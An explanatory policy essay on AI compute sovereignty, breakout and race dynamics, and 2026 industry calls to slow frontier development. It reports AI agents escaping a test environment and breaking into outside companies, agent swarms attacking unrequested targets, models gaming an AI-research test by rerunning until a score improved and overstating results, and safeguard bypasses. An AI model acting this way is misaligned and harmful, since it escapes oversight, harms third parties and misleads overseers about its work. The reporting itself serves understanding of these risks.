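The host country can cut the owner off from a data center in an afternoon, but it may struggle to use it. Its engineers would have to get the machines working without the owner's help and then find a good model to run on them.

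Something similar happened with aircraft. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia kept more than 400 planes that its airlines had leased from foreign companies, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts. Russian airlines kept many of the planes flying by stripping others for parts and importing more through third countries, so withholding parts was a slow and only partly effective punishment.

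AI chips would lose their value much faster than the atomic plants in the 1946 plan would have. If the world's compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a seized site with 3% of it would have about 0.5% two years later. So a host can permanently take compute away from a foreign owner, but the seizure adds much to the host's share for only a year or two.

The threat of seizure could still discourage a shut-off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion. But the company would bear most of that loss, and the US government would decide whether to cut off the host. Outsiders could also disrupt any standoff between the two governments. Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran has already attacked data centres with drones, and that rivals could target electricity, water or skilled staff instead of chips.

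### The shutdown of June 2026

Closed models are probably the easiest item in the table to withdraw. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered even foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

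Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the department acted after someone bypassed the models' safeguards and exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Customers could not avoid the shutdown by using a data centre in their own country. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic rather than to the platforms. A sovereign cloud in Paris would have kept running, but without these models.

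Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The department relied on general powers under a 2018 law, so the end of the Diffusion framework's controls on weights does not rule out another such order.

The shutdown may turn out to be a one-off, because American users lost access too and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single case, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. Developers also now have a good reason to build nationality checks, which would make another order less disruptive at home and so easier to issue.

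Allies have duplicated American technology for this reason before. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis, so Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

### What can a middle-sized state control?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such a state can control how it uses AI, but cannot guarantee itself the best models. It can spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build data centres that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Testing models and training people to operate them costs tens of millions a year. The state can also pass laws on who may see its data and audit the systems that use it.

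Training a leading model is out of reach for almost all countries. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, and staying at the frontier requires spending more every year. Britain is investing £2 billion to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Clancy and Naugle propose measuring AI sovereignty by the share of a country's compute that it controls and the share of its leading models that are its own. Britain could raise the first share considerably, but the second would be close to zero because Alphabet, an American company, owns DeepMind. Even the first share is hard to raise in practice. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American.

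Open models are the main fallback because nobody can switch off a copy that a country already has. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model that British and American government testers compared with the best closed ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. A country that relied on Kimi K3 for cyber defence would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model, but it would still have a capable system.

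Running Kimi K3 requires hardware as well as the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. The supply of future models is also uncertain, because China could stop its companies from releasing them openly, and in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching over.

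They also want governments to negotiate for continued access to the best models, with published criteria for any restriction, advance notice and exemptions for allies. The Netherlands has leverage because the United States needs its lithography machines, but most countries have much less.

A state that owns its data centres and stores open models there has a small compute enclave that no foreign government can simply switch off. The enclave could keep the state's ministries and power grid running through a dispute with the United States or China. It would do little to restrain either country, because both would have far more compute and newer models.

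## Could one holder of compute break out?

One country or company could break out if AI sped up AI research enough and rivals could not copy the results in time. A large share of the chips would help, but probably less than proportionally. By one estimate, nine times as much compute makes research only about three times as fast. Rivals have also tended to match a leader's models within a year. Both limits could weaken, because AI systems are taking over more of the research and developers are trying to make copying harder.

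### How chips become capability

A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more copies of them, and do more experiments. Experiments matter because many promising ideas for better algorithms fail when researchers test them.

Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a model, but they do not double the speed of research, because some experiments duplicate each other and others cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.

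In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in compute at about 9 to 1, which is within the range of other published ratios. A leading American laboratory has a smaller advantage, with about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two laboratories' models are equally good.

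If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *x*, then

3.5ˣ = 1.9

and *x* is about 0.5. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute. If each country pooled its compute in one project, the 9-to-1 advantage would make the American project about three times as fast. Parrack offers the 1.9 as a rough guess, so the exponent is no firmer than that.

A simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also implies that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute if staffing stays the same. It treats researchers' labour and compute for experiments as equally important, so a laboratory with the same staff would need four times the compute to double its pace. If AI systems did most of the labour, the pace would rise more steeply with compute, because extra chips would provide researchers as well as experiments.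 With no duplicated work or waiting, nine times the compute could then make research nine times as fast.

The American advantage would be much smaller if only China pooled its compute, a case Parrack considers. At the end of 2025, a Chinese national project with all of the country's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. If Google had given all 5 million of its H100-equivalents to its own laboratory, its research would have been about 1.6 times as fast as the Chinese project's. How far a country can get ahead therefore depends partly on whether its government can make competing companies share their compute.

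The United States' advantage over China in AI workers is closer to the full 9 to 1 ratio in compute. Parrack suggests that the United States could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker from China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other work. If five American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 13 times as much left.

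### When does a lead keep growing?

A simple growth model shows how a fixed advantage in compute could produce either a modest lead or a runaway one. Suppose a holder's capability *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · √*C* · *A*ˢ

where *C* is its compute and *k* is a constant. The exponent *s* is the strength of feedback, or how much a better model helps to produce the next improvement. If *s* is 0, better models do nothing to speed up research. If *s* is 1, a model twice as good makes research twice as fast.

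This is only an illustration. It assumes that two rivals start level, never buy another chip and learn nothing from each other.

Give the leader nine times as much compute, so that its √*C* is three times as large. If *s* is below 1, the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's approaches

3^(1/(1 − *s*))

That is 9 when *s* is 0.5 and 243 when *s* is 0.8. If *s* is exactly 1, both sides grow exponentially, but the leader's growth rate is three times as high, so the ratio increases without limit. If *s* is above 1, capability in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, and the leader gets there in a third of the time. Real capability cannot become infinite, so the equation would stop applying at some point, but the lead might be enormous by then.

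The table assumes that the rival begins at a pace that would double its capability in a year.

| Strength of feedback, *s* | Leader's advantage after 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.8 | 4.2-fold | 32-fold | 243-fold |
| 1 | 7.4-fold | 22,000-fold | No limit |
| 1.2 | 32-fold | No finite value | Leader runs away after 20 months |

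With weak feedback, the leader's advantage grows slowly and rivals have years to respond. The rival's delay keeps growing even when the ratio levels off, because the rival takes three times as long to reach any given level. It would arrive two years late at a level the leader reached in one year, and eight years late at one the leader reached in four.

Both sides would keep buying chips, but a holder would struggle to break out suddenly by buying more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the build time. Unless a holder had already built data centres in secret, a sudden lead would more likely come from better software.

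### How strong is the feedback?

Nobody has measured *s* directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a related number, *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the models Davidson discusses, software progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The growth model above has the same threshold at *s* = 1.

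Estimates of *r* from recent years may be too high, because some algorithms greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Developers have benefited from such techniques partly because they kept enlarging their training runs, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

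In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. At the old scale, it would have measured only a 2.5-fold gain. Using the smaller gain lowers *r* by about a quarter, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson expects the real error to be smaller because companies probably measure their progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data needed to determine its size.

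*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which compute is the bottleneck, so more human or AI labour cannot speed up algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only runaway by assumption. The paper defends the assumption as plausible and convenient, but the assumption is not evidence that *s* is low.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI systems are still bad at running a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. The target was a recent method developed by people, new to both models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's produced no improvement.

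Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score better, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still failed to match it fully. They seem to have had trouble carrying out a known idea, as well as finding a new one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

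These are small tests, and AI can speed up research considerably without being able to run a project alone. IFP sets out the case for expecting faster feedback. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's models now beat people at making AI training run faster in the same amount of time. In an open-ended safety project lasting under a week, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

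IFP also gives reasons for doubt. Epoch AI's benchmark data showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. Training data could become a bottleneck, and skill at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. Even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress.

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

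That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that if overall progress became twice as fast, researchers' labour must have sped up roughly tenfold. Training compute did not grow any faster, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Later improvements are harder to find, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold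 speed-up, but such self-reports are easy to get wrong.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people tried to make a training script run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compared two AI models on one task, it cannot confirm or refute a tenfold gain over working without AI.

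Even a reliable doubling would not show that *s* is above 1, because a single improvement in research tools could raise *k* instead. That would make research faster without starting a runaway. In the growth model, percentage growth on a fixed stock of chips speeds up by itself only if *s* is above 1. A better test is whether progress keeps accelerating over several generations of models, after allowing for growth in compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

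Rivals may not notice the start of a breakout. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. Companies' own warnings may also not be comparable. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google, in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, listed its own thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

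### How do followers catch up?

The growth model leaves out copying, which can shorten a lead even when the leader has far more chips. Some ideas spread because researchers publish them or change jobs, and anyone can download open-weight models themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

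A follower can also become dangerous without catching up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users.

Published ideas lower costs for everyone, so they do not necessarily narrow the gap between the leader and its followers. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains, if both sides benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Followers narrow the gap only when a technique helps them more than it helps the leader, or when the leader paid to discover it and they got it for free.

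A lag in months is easier to compare with a compute gap after converting it into a difference in cost. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A follower that is *m* months behind therefore pays roughly

13^(*m*/12)

times as much as the leader for the same result. That is 1.9 times as much with a three-month lag, 3.6 times with six months and 6.8 times with nine.

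These multiples apply to running models. For training, an older CNAS report estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer nine months behind would pay about 2.8 times as much to reach the same level.

A rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still fall further behind in cost if progress speeds up. If the cost of running models fell 13-fold every six months, a rival six months behind would pay 13 times as much as the leader, compared with 3.6 times today.

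Freedom Frequency estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to nine months behind American ones. At that lag, Chinese models would need 3.6 to 6.8 times as much compute to do work of the same quality, assuming they lag as much in efficiency as they do in ability. Since the United States also has nine times as much compute, it could do roughly 30 to 60 times as much AI work of a given quality. If China obtained the leading models, the American advantage would fall to about nine times.

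Distillation is one way to obtain part of that ability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The authors single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to stop.

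By late 2026, American companies and officials were trying to stop the distillation of American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that this crackdown and tighter export controls could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If so, part of China's recent closeness to the frontier came from distilling American models. IFP wants Congress and several federal agencies to help American companies detect and prevent the practice.

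A developer can check who its customers are and block accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. But it cannot hide the answers from paying customers without losing their business. The surest protection is to keep the best model private and use it only for research. The developer would lose revenue, but rivals could not copy its lead or easily measure it, so a leader attempting a breakout might well do this.

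A state that stole a model's weights would close the gap in models almost at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can steal weights or secrets, and thinks laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a cybersecurity startup, Hacktron, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. Companies may guard weights more carefully than accounts, but an intelligence agency has more people, money and time than a startup.

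A rival that stole the leader's model would soon fall behind again, because it would have fewer chips to run the model on and the leader's research would still be faster. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly, and how far it lagged would depend on how much the leader improved between thefts.

### When does more compute stop buying a lead?

More compute gives a lasting advantage in some abilities but not in others. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training over time with a developer whose budget stays flat. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the compute available to each grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster. A measure of performance *P* is "meek" if the gap between them disappears in the long run:

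*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0

Here *C*₀ is their initial compute, *t* is time, and the leader's growth factor *b* is larger than the follower's, *a*.

Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the maximum. Without a ceiling, the gap between them generally disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*. Increasing compute a million-fold, from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ operations, raises log log *C* by less than 6%.

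Two measures of the same skill can therefore give opposite results. A programming test score out of 100 has a ceiling, but the length of the longest project a model can complete does not.

Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. By the same rule, nine times as much compute would reduce errors by only 29%, for example from 1% per step to 0.7%. That difference would hardly matter in a one-step task, but in a 100-step task where any mistake means failure, it would raise the chance of success from 37% to 49%.

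A middle-sized country may not need the best model to run its tax office, because beyond a certain point a better model adds little to that work. Extra capability matters more in cyber conflict, where a defender's otherwise adequate system may fail against an attacker with a better one. Dividing compute might therefore spread the everyday benefits of AI while leaving a dangerous gap in security.

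The convergence result also depends on both developers having access to the same algorithms. If each kept its discoveries secret, the follower would have to rediscover them with fewer experiments, and the gap could last much longer.

### Could allies pool distant data centres?

Several smaller enclaves could limit a leader's advantage by working together. Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the world's AI compute, compared with 72% in the United States. If they pooled all of it in one project, the United States would have four times as much compute and do research about twice as fast. The real gap would be wider, because American companies own some of the data centres in those countries and could refuse to take part.

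Experiments are fairly easy to divide among countries, since each site can run its own and send back the results. Copies of a finished model can also work separately. Training one large model is harder to divide because the chips normally exchange updates after every step.

Sending a full set of updates for a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If sites exchange updates after every 10-second training step, their chips will spend most of their time waiting. But if each site trains by itself for 500 steps between exchanges, the transfer adds only about 3% to the total time.

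Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *DiLoCo* (2023). On small language models, it worked about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread across three continents. Leading models are far larger, and these experiments do not show that allies could train one as efficiently as a single company with a huge campus.

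The allies would also have to trust each other. In this kind of training, each site normally has a complete copy of the weights, so a country that left the project could take the model with it. Having several copies makes it harder for one member to exploit the others, but it also gives thieves more places to attack.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a compute coalition of democracies and argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. If the United States belonged to it, pooling would widen the gap with China. A pool without either of the two largest holders would be more useful for maintaining a balance, though it would still have much less compute than the United States.

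### What would make a lead decisive?

Even a very large lead over a nuclear-armed rival is decisive only if the leader can impose its will without suffering devastating retaliation. The most direct way would be to disable the rival's nuclear forces. AI might help find submarines and mobile launchers, break into command networks, or guide interceptors towards missiles in flight. All of this would have to work almost perfectly on the first attempt.

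Suppose the rival could launch 200 warheads and the leader could stop each one with 99% reliability. If the failures were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one warhead got through. In the earlier example, where a leader with 75 units of compute considered seizing another 15, the attack made sense only if the chance of retaliation was below one in six. To get the risk that low, the leader would need to stop each of the 200 warheads with about 99.9% reliability.

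That means cutting the failure rate to about one eleventh. If that rate fell as slowly with training compute as model errors do in Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, the leader would need several million times as much compute. Better sensors, weapons and algorithms would probably matter much more than a larger model, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why a ninefold advantage in chips is very far from a reliable defence against nuclear weapons.

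However, failures might not be independent. An attack on a command network could disable hundreds of missiles at once through a single flaw, or it could fail completely. The leader could not fully rehearse the attack on the real network without risking discovery, so even with a decisive advantage, it might not be confident enough to use it.

The leader would also have to move faster than its rivals could respond. Within hours, rivals could put their forces on alert or give commanders authority to launch if communications failed. Over months, they could copy the leader's models, hide more launchers or restore backup systems that do not depend on computers. The leader's software might improve within weeks, but interceptors and undersea sensors would still have to be manufactured. A cyberattack needs the least new hardware, so it is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into a military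 advantage.

A leader could also gain enormous influence without attacking anyone. Anthropic, which supports tighter export controls, describes a scenario for 2028 in which the United States has protected its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. China might then have to accept terms it disliked, but it would still have its nuclear weapons and could refuse demands that threatened its survival. The United States would have a strong bargaining position but not yet a decisive strategic advantage.

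Rivals would probably have years to copy the leader or protect their nuclear forces if feedback stays below the runaway threshold, but they might have only months if it rises above it. For some of those months, they could be unaware that the leader had better models it hadn't released.

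## Would rivals race or attack?

Dividing compute can speed up AI development, because each holder sees the others building data centres and cannot tell whether they want to defend themselves or to dominate. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like a threat to the other. Even without buying more chips, a holder can finish its models sooner by testing them less, which makes an accident more likely. A state that expects to lose the race could instead sabotage the leader's data centres.

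### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rivals would give up to finish first. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

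A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

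*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions. When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ, which is also what it could expect from winning. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The leader can therefore keep its precautions, without tempting the second team to compete, up to

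*s* = Δ/*e*

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, meaning that a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference in capability between the best and worst possible teams.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
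|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More competitors and more hostility both increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble.

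As an exception to the rule about numbers, extra teams make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real developers. But the model is evidence against dividing compute among many contenders. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them is useful only in very specific situations.

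However, not every enclave is a contender. A country that uses its chips to run open models for its ministries is not trying to finish first, so it does not add to *n*. Giving the same country enough compute to train a leading model would increase *n*.

### Longer races and inspections

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety only once. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions or moves faster and risks a setback or a penalty. In short races, teams that ignore safety tend to win, even when everyone would be better off with careful development. In longer races, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules could do harm.

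This makes the strength of feedback in AI research doubly important. If a small lead can grow into dominance within months, rivals are in the kind of short race where skipping precautions is an advantage. If progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down instead, a careless developer's mistakes have more time to set that developer back.

The finding about knowledge concerns rivals' capabilities, not their precautions. In the model, teams cannot agree to be careful together. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, and that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust this requires. By their reasoning, the ideal inspection would show how careful a rival is without revealing how far ahead it is. Such an inspection would be difficult to design, because inspectors who examine an AI system's safety tests will usually learn what the system can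 do.

### Is a wide lead safer than a close race?

The formula Δ/*e* supports the argument for seeking a lead, because a team can be careful without being overtaken only if it is far ahead of its rivals.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. It argues that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government stopped chip smuggling and prevented Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and distilling American models. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is well ahead. Above all, it fears that the Chinese government would use the best models for repression at home and military advantage abroad.

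The company points to weak safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers have been less careful about misuse, but it does not show that American developers would become more careful with a bigger lead.

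American developers might not use a lead over China for safety work. In the model, Δ is the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, and the nearest rival of each leading American developer is another American developer. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google. A national lead therefore gives time for safety work only if the country's companies agree to use it that way.

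Enmity affects safety as much as the size of the lead does. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its rival's enmity is 0.4, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. If cutting off the rival's chips doubles both the lead, to 0.4, and the rival's enmity, to 0.8, the safety level is still 0.5.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count as a lead, how a slightly better model turns into military dominance, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question is the hardest for Anthropic. Its favourable scenario for 2028 describes the American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression, but China could as easily see it as a reason to act before it is too late. This is the commitment problem again, because the United States cannot credibly promise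 to show restraint once it is far ahead.

Anthropic also argues that "race" is a misleading word because there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good. If so, the 2013 model exaggerates the pressure on both sides, since a side that lost one round would have time to recover. The case for hurrying to lock in a lead by 2028 would also be weaker.

### The call to slow down together

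On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

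The statement had 1,324 signatures when the software developer Willison wrote about it. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

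Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. All the developers might be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slows alone loses customers and influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* concludes that companies and countries would need a way to verify that everyone else was keeping to an agreement to slow down.

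Critics responded at once. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that the industry wanted rules that suited it, that the signatories were naive about China, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last complaint has some force. The signatories say competition prevents them from stopping, but it only makes stopping harder, and a few of them run their companies' research.

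In early August the US government agreed with the large developers on a framework for voluntary government review of their leading models, but did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

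Four days after that resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower progress. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are finally advanced enough for useful safety research.

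The plan has three parts:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

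Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed the plan by that evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all three companies, had publicly opposed slowing down.

On 29 September, six companies including Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu summarizes its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start".

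*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also admits that Anthropic's strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over how carefully others work but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

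### Objections from both sides

Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think it would be too dangerous for the United States to slow down. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, a nine-month lead would last only 18 months. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is only partly true. Followers copy the leader's models through distillation, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down.

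Amodei tried to answer this worry in advance. In the September essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. The US government has since restricted remote access. If the controls hold China back, American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

To Beijing, the same controls looked like the plan's real purpose. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds that US policy since 2022 has similarly promoted American progress towards human-level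 AI while slowing China's.

So the measure that would let the United States slow down also makes a slowdown less acceptable to China. A government that already has less compute has little reason to accept a limit on its pace if the other side won't promise it any chips in return. The two governments have agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could help with accidents, where their interests overlap most, but it doesn't limit either country's compute or pace.

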